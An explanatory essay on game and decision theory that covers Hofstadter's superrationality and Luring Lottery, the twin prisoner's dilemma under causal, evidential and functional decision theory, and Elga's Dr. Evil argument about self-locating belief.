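Many people asked Hofstadter why a player who rolls badly shouldn't send a telegram anyway, since she can't win without sending one and would have a 38 per cent chance if the others stuck to their dice. He replied that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die, and that a superrational player would have no trouble holding back. For people with less willpower, he imagined a button marked R that rolls the die and automatically sends or withholds the telegram.

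His reply works against a player who plans to ignore the die, because if everyone did that, twenty telegrams would arrive. It is less convincing against a player who wants to roll again. Suppose she reapplies the superrational rule after a bad roll, assuming that everyone else who rolled badly will do as she does. If none of them rolls again, she can't win. If they all do, she has about a 0.7 per cent chance. The same argument applies after a second bad roll, and if the players keep rolling until they succeed, all twenty send telegrams. They have to apply the rule once, to their whole plan, and then stick to the plan even when reapplying the rule would favour another roll. Superrational players might therefore welcome the R button too.

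### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended the June column by announcing a real game, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter by sending *Scientific American* a postcard with a positive whole number on it, which counted as that number of entries. A person who wrote 100 was 100 times as likely to win as someone who wrote 1. But the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

Two entries are less of a disaster here than in the Platonia dilemma, because they only halve the prize. The players can therefore afford to enter a little more often. If many players each enter once with a small probability, and λ is the average number of entries, the chance of exactly k entries is close to e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. With k entries the prize is $1,000,000/k, so the expected prize is

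$1,000,000 × Σ e^(−λ)λ^k / (k! × k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The expected prize is highest when λ, the expected number of entries, is about 1.5, so the best die has about two thirds as many faces as there are players. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to take part, which calls for a die with 6,667 faces. There is a 22 per cent chance that nobody enters, but the expected prize is nearly $520,000, or about $52 per player. If all 10,000 sent in a 1, the prize would be $100, or one cent per player.

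It is easy to give the Platonia answer by mistake. In *Superrationality*, a contributor to an online mailing list recalls working out that each of N players should enter with probability 1/N. The mistake would have cost the players very little, since the expected prize would still have been about $485,000.

Over 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Hofstadter published part of the count:

| Number of entries claimed | People who claimed it |
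|---|---|
| One | 1,133 |
| Two to nine | 82 |
| Ten | 49 |
| A hundred | 61 |
| A thousand | 46 |
| A million | 33 |
| A billion | 11 |
| Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10^23) | 1 |
| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 9 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) | 14 |

Other people filled their postcards with nines or factorial signs, and a few used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest. He never found out who had won, but it didn't matter because the prize was almost zero.

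Hofstadter thought the real cooperators were the readers who worked out the right die, rolled it and, most likely, didn't enter. A few people wrote to say they had done this. Many of those who sent in a 1 congratulated themselves on cooperating, but he was right to disagree, because the 1,133 single entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900.

The enormous numbers are harder to interpret. If a player ignores superrationality and treats the others' entries as fixed at a total of M, she can expect 1,000,000 × x/(x + M)² dollars from x entries. This is highest when x equals M, so she should send only as many entries as everyone else put together. Someone who wrote down a googolplex was unlikely to be maximising his winnings by either method. Hofstadter reports that many of these people felt sure they would "win", so they seem to have cared more about coming first than about the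 money. He had told his twenty friends not to play for first place. The lottery shows that a large crowd won't cooperate just because a magazine has printed the argument for it, but it is poor evidence about how people reason when they want the money.

### Games that are not symmetric

The diagonal doesn't settle the choice when the players are in different positions. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Tohmé and Viglizzo give the first person 2 if both go to the boxing and 1 if both go to the ballet, reverse these payoffs for the second person, and give both nothing if they go to different events. No outcome on the diagonal is best for both. Randomising doesn't help, because the first person's expected payoff is highest when both always choose boxing, and the second's is highest when both always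 choose ballet.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* proposes a method that doesn't use the diagonal. It assumes that each player is rational and correctly foresees what the other will do. Both assumptions must hold even in cases that don't come about, so if a player had chosen differently, the other would have foreseen that too. The method also requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes and that nobody randomises, so it doesn't apply to the Platonia dilemma.

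The players find the superrational choice by eliminating outcomes. Each player first finds the worst payoff that each of her moves could bring. The highest of these is her guarantee, the most she can be sure of getting whatever the other player does. A player who foresaw an outcome that gave her less than her guarantee would have chosen the guaranteed payoff instead, so the players eliminate every such outcome. The guarantees may rise when fewer outcomes are left, so the players repeat the process until at most one outcome remains. If one does, it is the game's Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

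In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. This eliminates the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets 0. In the outcomes that remain, cooperating guarantees 3 and defecting only 1, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

The method is more interesting in a game with no symmetry, such as this one from the same paper, in which the row player's payoffs again come first:

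| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom dominates for the row player, since it gives her more than Top or Middle in every column. The column player's best reply to Bottom is Right, so the Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. Both would prefer the top left outcome, where the row player gets 6 and the column player gets 8.

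1. The row player can guarantee herself 5 by playing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by playing Right. Only three outcomes pay both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).
2. With only these three left, Top guarantees the row player 6, while Bottom guarantees her only 5. Left guarantees the column player 8. The only outcome that meets both guarantees is (6, 8), so the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Left.

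A game has at most one Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. While two or more outcomes remain, at least one player has moves that guarantee different payoffs, so another outcome must be eliminated. No outcome in the table is better for both players than the equilibrium, because such an outcome would have survived every round that the equilibrium survived.

The row player could object that if the column player is going to choose Left, Bottom would pay the row player 7 instead of 6. Under the method, though, if the row player had chosen Bottom, the column player would have foreseen it and would not have chosen Left, because Left would then have paid the column player 0. This assumes more than Hofstadter's argument does. He could say that players in the same position will reason their way to the same move. Here the players have different moves and payoffs, so "she will choose as I do" has no clear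 meaning, and the method replaces it with "she would have foreseen whatever I did". That makes the column player much more like the Being in Newcomb's problem than like a twin.

Sometimes every outcome is eliminated. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee himself 1 by swerving, which eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees him 3, because the only outcome left for a driver who goes straight is the one where the other swerves. Both drivers therefore insist on 3, but no outcome gives 3 to both. The Battle of the Sexes has no equilibrium of this kind either. About 9 million of 12 million sampled three-by-three games had one.

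Chicken poses a problem for the idea that this method extends superrationality. The game is symmetric, and superrational drivers both swerve, but the method gives no answer because the game has no Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. When a symmetric game does have one, it is always the outcome that superrational players would choose, but the method fails to solve some games that Hofstadter's rule can solve.

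### What the players have to believe

Finding the best outcome on the diagonal doesn't show that anyone will aim for it, so Tohmé and Viglizzo define superrational types. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to game theory as summaries of everything a player believes, including her beliefs about the other players' beliefs. A player with a superrational type is certain that the others share her type and will make a best move on the diagonal.

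An example in the paper shows why a player has to be certain of the other player's move as well as their type. In a prisoner's dilemma, players of one pair of types are certain of each other and expect cooperation, while players of another pair are equally certain of each other and expect defection. Both pairs are consistent, much like Hofstadter's two kinds of society, so believing that the other player thinks alike is not enough to get cooperation.

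Tohmé and Viglizzo's assumption that only one move is best can fail in very simple games. In one of their examples, two players choose between moves a, b and c. They get 3 each if they both choose a or both choose b, 2 each if they both choose c, and nothing if their choices differ. Since a and b are equally good when the players' choices match, one superrational player may choose a while the other chooses b. If they have no way to single out one of the two and each picks at random, they get 1.5 each on average. They would do better to choose c, which gives them less than a matching choice of a or b but can be singled out because no other move ties with it.

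## Why do decision theorists disagree about choosing against an exact copy?

Hofstadter's friends could always suspect that the other players thought differently from them. That excuse is missing in a twin prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact or near-exact copy of oneself. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version that uses the amounts of money from Newcomb's problem. These are the agent's own winnings, and her twin faces the same table:

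| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twins choose in separate rooms and can't communicate, but they know they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each wants money for herself and doesn't care what the other gets. Decision theorists can agree that the twins will make the same choice, but they disagree about whether this gives either twin a reason to cooperate.

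### The case for defecting

Nothing the agent does can affect what happens in the other room, and whatever her twin chooses, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. CDT therefore recommends defecting. This argument does not depend on how alike the two players are, so someone who accepts it can grant that the twin is a perfect copy and still see no reason to cooperate.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz applies this reasoning to a woman called Twinky and her clone. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess. He accepts that pairs who stay silent do better, but he considers this just one of several situations, long familiar to decision theorists, in which being irrational leads to a better outcome.

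Schwarz also discusses an argument about a well-informed friend, which philosophers usually apply to Newcomb's problem. A friend who can see what the twin has chosen will advise the agent to defect, whatever the choice was. The agent already knows what the advice would be, so she doesn't need to hear it. But with exact copies, it matters that the friend stays quiet, because if the friend speaks, the agent has heard something her twin hasn't, and the two may no longer match.

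Under CDT, an agent who doesn't know which of the two copies she is should still defect. Whichever she is, she can't causally affect the other player's choice, and defecting pays her $1,000 more. The same uncertainty can matter in other problems. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that CDT recommends one-boxing to someone who may be the predictor's simulation, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the real person to get the million. But this argument applies only if the simulation wants the real person to be rich, and the twins don't care about each other.

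Neal, a statistician, defends defecting against people who are merely similar to oneself. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can now defect by secretly replacing that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. If many embezzlers from one population form pairs at random, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators do better on average only if there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and people meet partners from their own group. Neal would still defect, because nobody can choose which group she belongs to. He suspects that people who feel uneasy about this object morally to players who care only about money.

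Exact copies are the extreme version of Neal's second arrangement, since both members of each pair make the same choice. Cooperators therefore average $999,000 more than defectors, and a causal decision theorist has to dismiss that difference as irrelevant to what either twin should do.

### The gap in Hofstadter's argument

The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes as a leading defender of maximising one's own utility, calls the superrational argument the "fallacy of the twins". He agrees that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice, but he thinks it is a fallacy for one player to reason as if the other would match any choice she made. If that were true, there would be only one decision to make, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

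If reason dictates defecting, rational players all defect, and their choices match only because they all follow reason. Hofstadter's comparison of $57 with $19 relies on the claim "If I chose C, so would they". But in that case a player who chose C would be making a mistake, and the others' rationality is no reason to expect them to make it too. If she is also certain to be rational, she can't choose C, and the $57 outcome cannot happen. That outcome is possible only if reason dictates C, which is what Hofstadter set out to prove.

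Hofstadter offers a partial answer with his sealed envelopes. If logic now leads a player to choose D, it has already led the others to choose D too. But like his concert story, this argument only works against a player who hopes to exploit the others. It leaves only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and it doesn't show which of them reason leads to.

The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his clone or his twin, and wavered only about his mirror image. Whatever his reasons, the exception makes sense for a causal decision theorist. A player's reflection moves because she does, so by cooperating she would cause it to cooperate. Her choice would not cause a clone in another room to cooperate, even if the clone had the same reasons for acting as she did. Smullyan eventually conceded that the problem was probably "a lot knottier" than either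 he or Hofstadter suspected.

### When the copy cannot choose differently

The gap is narrower if the players match for some reason other than their rationality. Suppose they are two runs of the same deterministic computer program with exactly the same input, so they always give the same output. Both runs then make the same choice, whether it results from a bug or from brilliant reasoning. "If I choose C, so will my copy" is now true whether or not C is rational, so a player can rely on it without first working out which choice is rational.

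A reader of Schwarz's post brought up the philosopher John Leslie's 1991 paper *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*. In its example, someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, and by doing so ensures that the clone kills one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation".

An agent choosing against an exact copy knows in advance that one run of the program can't cooperate while the other defects. The argument for defecting depends on those mismatched outcomes, because it compares mutual cooperation with defecting against a cooperative twin, and mutual defection with cooperating alone. One of the two matching outcomes is also impossible, since the program will give only one output, but the agent doesn't know which one until she has decided. The same is true of any decision a deterministic agent makes.

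CDT also assigns each option a value that the agent knows she won't receive. If she initially thinks her copy is as likely to cooperate as to defect, CDT values cooperating at $500,000 and defecting at $501,000. But she knows that she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects.

A causal decision theorist can reply that these values are for ranking acts and aren't forecasts. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. In CDT, the agent treats her act like that push. She supposes that her act is different while everything it doesn't cause stays the same. A defender of cooperation will object that the program itself produces the output, without anyone intervening from outside, and that if somebody had tampered with one of the runs, it would no longer be a copy.

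The deterministic copy therefore answers the objection that players are sure to match only if they are rational. Neither it nor any further detail about the copy could settle whether an agent should think of her own choice as an outside intervention. But it does make defecting harder to defend. When a causal decision theorist plays against Hofstadter's friends, the choices she holds fixed really could have differed from hers, whereas with a deterministic copy she has to base her decision on outcomes that she knows can't occur.

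### Two reasons to cooperate with a twin

Against an exact copy, EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, regardless of why the twins match. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar link between beliefs in artificial agents that are part of the world they model. Such an agent can treat its beliefs about its own behaviour as information about the behaviour of a copy, or of other agents that share some of its subroutines.

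EDT can also recommend cooperating when the correlation is very weak. With the payoffs above, it does so if the chance of a match is more than 50.05 per cent whichever way the agent chooses. In Neal's example, Alice doesn't know what fraction of people like her would cooperate, so her own decision is evidence about it. Suppose she already knows as much as if she had watched some number of similar people choose, half of them cooperating and half defecting. Neal calculates that EDT still recommends cooperating as long as that number is below 1,000.

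Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are much less favourable to cooperation, because the temptation to defect is large compared with the reward for cooperating. EDT then recommends cooperating only if the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A player with no idea what fraction of people cooperate might think every fraction equally likely. She should then expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if she cooperates, and one third if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 per pairing, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 1/3, or about 2.33. So even under EDT, being typical isn't a strong enough reason to cooperate in the game Hofstadter's friends played.

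Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recommend cooperating with a twin for a different reason. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. Under FDT, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Both twins run the same function, so if its output were "cooperate", both would cooperate and each would get $1,000,000.

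Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give formulas that make the three theories easy to compare. They divide each state of the world into factors K, which the act A doesn't influence, and factors C, which it does. The first sum in each formula runs over K and the second over C:

EDT: Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K and A) × U(K and C and A)

CDT: Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K and A) × U(K and C and A)

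FDT uses the same formula as CDT but separates K from C differently. CDT puts the twin's choice in K because the agent's act doesn't cause it, while FDT puts it in C because it depends on the output of the procedure that both twins run. FDT is therefore closer to CDT than its advice about twins suggests. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends FDT, argues that EDT takes spurious correlations into account and that CDT wrongly dismisses correlations that matter to the decision.

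### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT can disagree when something other than shared reasoning produces the correlation. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary genetic condition that makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless, but smokers still get cancer more often than non-smokers because more of them have the lesion. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that statisticians know this pattern as confounding.

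Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, and that everyone with the lesion, and nobody else, gets cancer. Smoking is worth 10 to someone who enjoys it, and cancer is worth −100. EDT gives smoking an expected value of 10 − 80 = −70 and not smoking an expected value of −20, so it seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. Under CDT, smoking is worth 10 more than not smoking whatever the chance of having the lesion, so the agent should smoke. FDT agrees with CDT here, because the lesion doesn't run the agent's decision procedure and would be there whatever the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an advantage of FDT over EDT.

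Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, a person who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't, so EDT recommends smoking too. Schwarz does not favour EDT, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss it too quickly. He notes that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that EDT would give bad advice only in very unusual medical cases.

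Ahmed argues, in a passage that Neal quotes, that the same defence doesn't undermine EDT's reason for cooperating with a twin. Even if Alice already knows her own inclinations, her final choice can still be evidence about Sue's, because what they share may be a way of deliberating. Alice can't know the result of that deliberation until she has finished, however much she knows about her desires beforehand or her leanings along the way. This argument applies even more strongly to an exact copy, and it means that EDT can treat shared reasoning differently from a shared urge without adopting FDT.

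EDT and FDT disagree more directly in a variation on the prisoner's dilemma in which two strangers reason in completely different ways but carry the same gene, which pushes people towards the same choice without their noticing. They make the same choice 80 per cent of the time, which is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating even with Hofstadter's payoffs. FDT recommends defecting, because the other player isn't using the agent's decision procedure.

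| Case | What produces the correlation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | The same decision procedure | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Strangers with the same gene | An unnoticed common cause | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Smoking lesion, noticeable urge | A common cause that works through the urge | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Smoking lesion, no noticeable urge | An unnoticed common cause | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

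EDT is closer to Hofstadter's statistical reason for expecting a match, which is that people are much alike. A player who treats herself as a sample of the other players is using her choice as evidence about theirs, and it doesn't matter why they resemble her. FDT is closer to his logical reason, which is that a valid argument leads everyone who follows it to the same answer. But his logical reason requires the players to reason well, while in FDT two copies with the same faulty procedure are linked just as tightly as two perfect logicians.

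Neither theory guarantees the cooperation Hofstadter hoped for. He listed failing to vote in a crucial election as a typical defection. Neal imagines a selfish voter who is tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people to be liberal and conscientiousness inclines them to be conservative, and she supports the liberal candidate. She thinks other conscientious people will decide whether to vote much as she does, but most of them support the conservative. Under EDT, she should stay at home because her voting would be evidence that they will vote too.

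Neal finds this reasoning bizarre and takes it as evidence for CDT. But FDT might give the same advice, if conscientious people use the same procedure to decide whether to vote. Superrationality doesn't apply because the game isn't symmetric, since the people who think like the voter want a different result.

Isaacs and Levinstein give a stronger case against EDT that involves no lesion or hidden urge. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that indicates the result, red for tails and green for heads, and is right nine times out of ten. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round it is. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

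If John doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he must be seeing either red twice or green and then red. With two reds, the second light adds no information, so the chance of torture is still 90 per cent. With green and then red, the evidence from the two lights cancels out and the chance is 50 per cent. He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his confidence is between 50 and 90 per cent. EDT therefore recommends paying, as long as he dreads torture enough, even though the money can't change how the coin landed.

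CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. FDT lets John treat his matching choices as one decision, but the coin doesn't depend on that decision. Isaacs and Levinstein add that a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike could replace the two rounds. They admit that their calculation relies on a disputed view of self-locating belief, and that on a rival view paying wouldn't make torture seem any less likely.

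### Objections to functional decision theory

FDT has a problem much like the gap in Hofstadter's argument, because the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it may not give. If the function's output is "defect", supposing that it is "cooperate" is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 49. Schwarz points out that mathematicians do make impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the supposition that FDT recommends cooperating would imply both that the twin cooperates and that she defects.

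He adds that the agent's degrees of belief might no longer obey the laws of probability, because she would still be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have not worked out an account of such suppositions, and consider this the main open question for their theory.

Schwarz suggests that FDT could be repaired by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who cooperates in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility and not a mathematical falsehood. An exact copy is the same kind of person, so this should still favour cooperating with a twin. But it would bring FDT closer to earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, in which agents evaluate dispositions instead of single acts. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mention neither Fisher nor Gauthier.

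A second objection concerns their claim that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Pairs of twins who both follow FDT do better than pairs who both follow CDT, but if the other player's choice is held fixed, a player always gets more by defecting than by cooperating. Sjölander complains more generally that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His own measure compares theories by supposing that someone enforces each of them throughout a population, for instance through education.

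Sjölander's measure would favour FDT and EDT over CDT for pairs of exact copies, because both copies would learn the same theory. A causal decision theorist could accept this result. CDT would recommend that an educator teach both copies to cooperate, because the teaching would cause both to do so. But it wouldn't follow that either copy, alone in her room, has a reason to cooperate.

Schwarz would rather change what people want than how they decide. If Twinky cared as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she would consider the total of the two. If the clone stays silent, that total is two years when Twinky stays silent and ten when she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT no longer favours confessing. This is a sensible way to design people or machines that cooperate, but it doesn't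 answer the original question, which was about players who don't care about each other.

In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case.

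One reader objected that the story is contradictory if father and son are certain to choose alike, since the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. Schwarz answered that he had not assumed certainty. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a defence of FDT, accepts the recommendation and says that agents who do best on average would have the children. This position is consistent, but it implies that a man who already exists should make himself miserable for the sake of having been born.

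The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that people who are certain what each option will bring them should take the best one, and FDT violates this principle. In Schwarz's example, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and nobody will ever blackmail him again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. A defender of FDT replied in the comments that the man can't assume he is real, since he might be a hypothetical version of himself whose response determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

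These objections have less force against cooperating with a twin. The agent doesn't know the twin's choice when she decides, so she isn't giving up a payoff she is certain to get. One can therefore reject FDT's advice about blackmail and still cooperate with an exact copy, as EDT recommends. Schwarz is less critical of evidential reasoning than of FDT. Commenting on Ahmed's view that the only realistic Newcomb problems are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, he writes that neither EDT's answer nor CDT's is "obviously wrong".

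## Should Dr. Evil believe that he may be the duplicate?

Whether Dr. Evil should surrender depends on how confident he should be that he is Dup, the copy in the PDF's lab. Elga mostly discusses this question of belief and doesn't mention Hofstadter.

Elga thinks Dr. Evil would be wrong to dismiss such a message, even if he had prepared himself for it. Dr. Evil might have reasoned beforehand that however many copies the PDF makes, their mistaken certainty that they are Dr. Evil gives him no reason to doubt who he is. Elga's reason for disagreeing is that once the message arrives, the reader knows that two people are in exactly his state of mind.

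### Why his memories don't settle the matter

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, and people are normally right to trust their memories. To explain why he can't rely on them here, Elga uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will feel the same, because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking earlier, but he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember waking earlier at 2:00 either.

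When his night in the trunk began at 9:00, O'Leary could be confident that his state of mind then would never occur again. At 1:00, he knows that his state of mind occurs twice that night and that it misleads him one of those times. The PDF's message puts Dr. Evil in the same position, except that he is unsure who he is rather than what time it is.

He doesn't have to distrust his memories completely. Elga imagines someone who learns that he has received transplanted memories of another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. He can be sure that somebody held the bear and that it wasn't him. Similarly, the reader of the message can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life while doubting that he lived it.

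### The indifference principle

O'Leary's case suggests that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is, but not how unsure he should be. To settle that, Elga uses David Lewis's idea of a centred world, which is a possible world (a complete way things could be) plus a particular person and time in it. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike to the people at their centres. His indifference principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree of belief. O'Leary should therefore be 50 per cent confident that it is 1:00, and the reader of the message should be 50 per cent confident that he is Dup.

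Elga distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that any two predicaments that feel alike deserve equal credence, even if they belong to different possible worlds. He calls the stronger claim absurd. It would require someone eating breakfast to think it as likely that he is a brain in a vat, in a world where a machine feeds him the experience, as that he is really eating. Elga's own principle applies only to predicaments within one world, so people who accept it can still think that the world with the vat is very improbable.

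The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how narrow the principle is. A coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't tell her awakenings apart. As *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out, the principle requires equal credence in the two tails awakenings, but it doesn't allow her to give each of the three awakenings a credence of one third simply because they feel the same. The heads awakening belongs to a different possible world, so Elga needs a separate argument to include it.

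Elga's principle does have sceptical consequences for someone who believes that he has duplicates. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many such brains and their experiences match his, the principle implies that he should be confident that he is one of them.

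### The coin toss and the coma

Elga tries to derive the principle from judgements about a simpler case called Duplication, in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake in identical surroundings and feel exactly alike. Al knew the plan in advance, so when he wakes he is unsure only whether he is Al or the duplicate.

Elga then adds a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In this version, Toss and Duplication, the researchers toss the coin while Al sleeps and duplicate him however it lands. The toss makes no difference to the duplication, so it shouldn't affect how confident Al is that he is Al. It does give Elga something with a known chance to compare that confidence with. He makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

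1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. Supposing that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent.
3. Supposing that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, the coin and his identity are independent, so his credences in the four possibilities are:

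| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **He is Al** | 0.1a | 0.9a |
| **He is the duplicate** | 0.1(1 − a) | 0.9(1 − a) |

The third claim concerns only the top left and bottom right cells. It requires that

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

which simplifies to a = 1 − a, so a is one half. Elga's own proof takes more steps to reach the same result, and in an appendix he extends it to any two similar centred worlds, including ones that differ only in time.

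The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with another case, Coma, in which the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but then leave one of the two in a coma. Al wakes if the coin landed heads, and the duplicate wakes if it landed tails. Whoever wakes therefore knows exactly what is supposed in the third claim. Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because he has neither gained nor lost any information about the coin since he went to sleep. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would wake up thinking "I made it!" and conclude that the coin had landed heads. But he knew the night before that whoever woke up would be tempted to think this, and that it would probably be false.

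### Is the derivation circular?

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) agree that Coma is the right test of the third claim, but they think Elga misjudges it. Al went to sleep certain that he was Al, and he has lost that certainty. He has also learned that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. His confidence that it landed heads should therefore depend on how likely he thinks it is that he is Al.

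The left-hand side of the equation above gives his credence in heads for any starting value of a. If he would be 50 per cent confident of being Al in Toss and Duplication, his credence in heads in Coma is 10 per cent, as Elga says. If he would be 90 per cent confident, it is 50 per cent, and if he would be 99 per cent confident, it is about 92 per cent. Each of these combinations is consistent. Elga's 10 per cent is correct only if a is one half, which is what Elga is trying to prove.

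Elga replied in an email that his argument wouldn't be circular if people found the third claim credible without already accepting the indifference principle. Azhar and colleagues agree, but they don't find the claim credible independently of the principle. They still consider the principle a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they think that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

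The 10 per cent in Coma has a better justification than the one Elga gives. Exactly one person wakes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this person is Al. If the experiment were run a thousand times, about a hundred of the people who woke would be originals. Someone who starts out confident that he is Al can object that he isn't just "the person who woke", but it is hard to see what else he has to go on, since the duplicate would feel equally confident.

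The philosopher Emily Adlam rejects the last step, from Coma back to Toss and Duplication. Her *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes "pure" self-locating uncertainty, where all the possibilities belong to one world, from a "superficial" kind, where each belongs to a different world. A man who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only the superficial kind, because how long he slept is an ordinary fact about the world. Al's uncertainty in Coma is superficial too, since the two remaining possibilities differ in how the coin landed. In Toss and Duplication, his uncertainty about who he is would persist even if he knew how the coin landed. Adlam thinks that Coma has a right answer, but that it can't be carried over to Toss and Duplication, which may not have one.

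Elga partly answers this with a variant called Delayed Coma. Al and the duplicate both wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide which of them goes into a coma. Whoever stays awake has started in Toss and Duplication and then learned what the waker in Coma knows. Elga argues that shortening the delay to thirty seconds, or to nothing, shouldn't change what that person ought to believe. This makes it harder to treat the two cases as different in kind, although Adlam can reply that Al's beliefs during the five minutes were already unconstrained.

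*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that probability theory alone doesn't imply the indifference principle, so any defence needs a further assumption. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, assume that someone's credence in being a particular one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on the state of their environment. They derive equal credence in being Dr. Evil and being Dup from a strengthened version of this assumption. They warn that the proof is so quick that readers may doubt the assumption.

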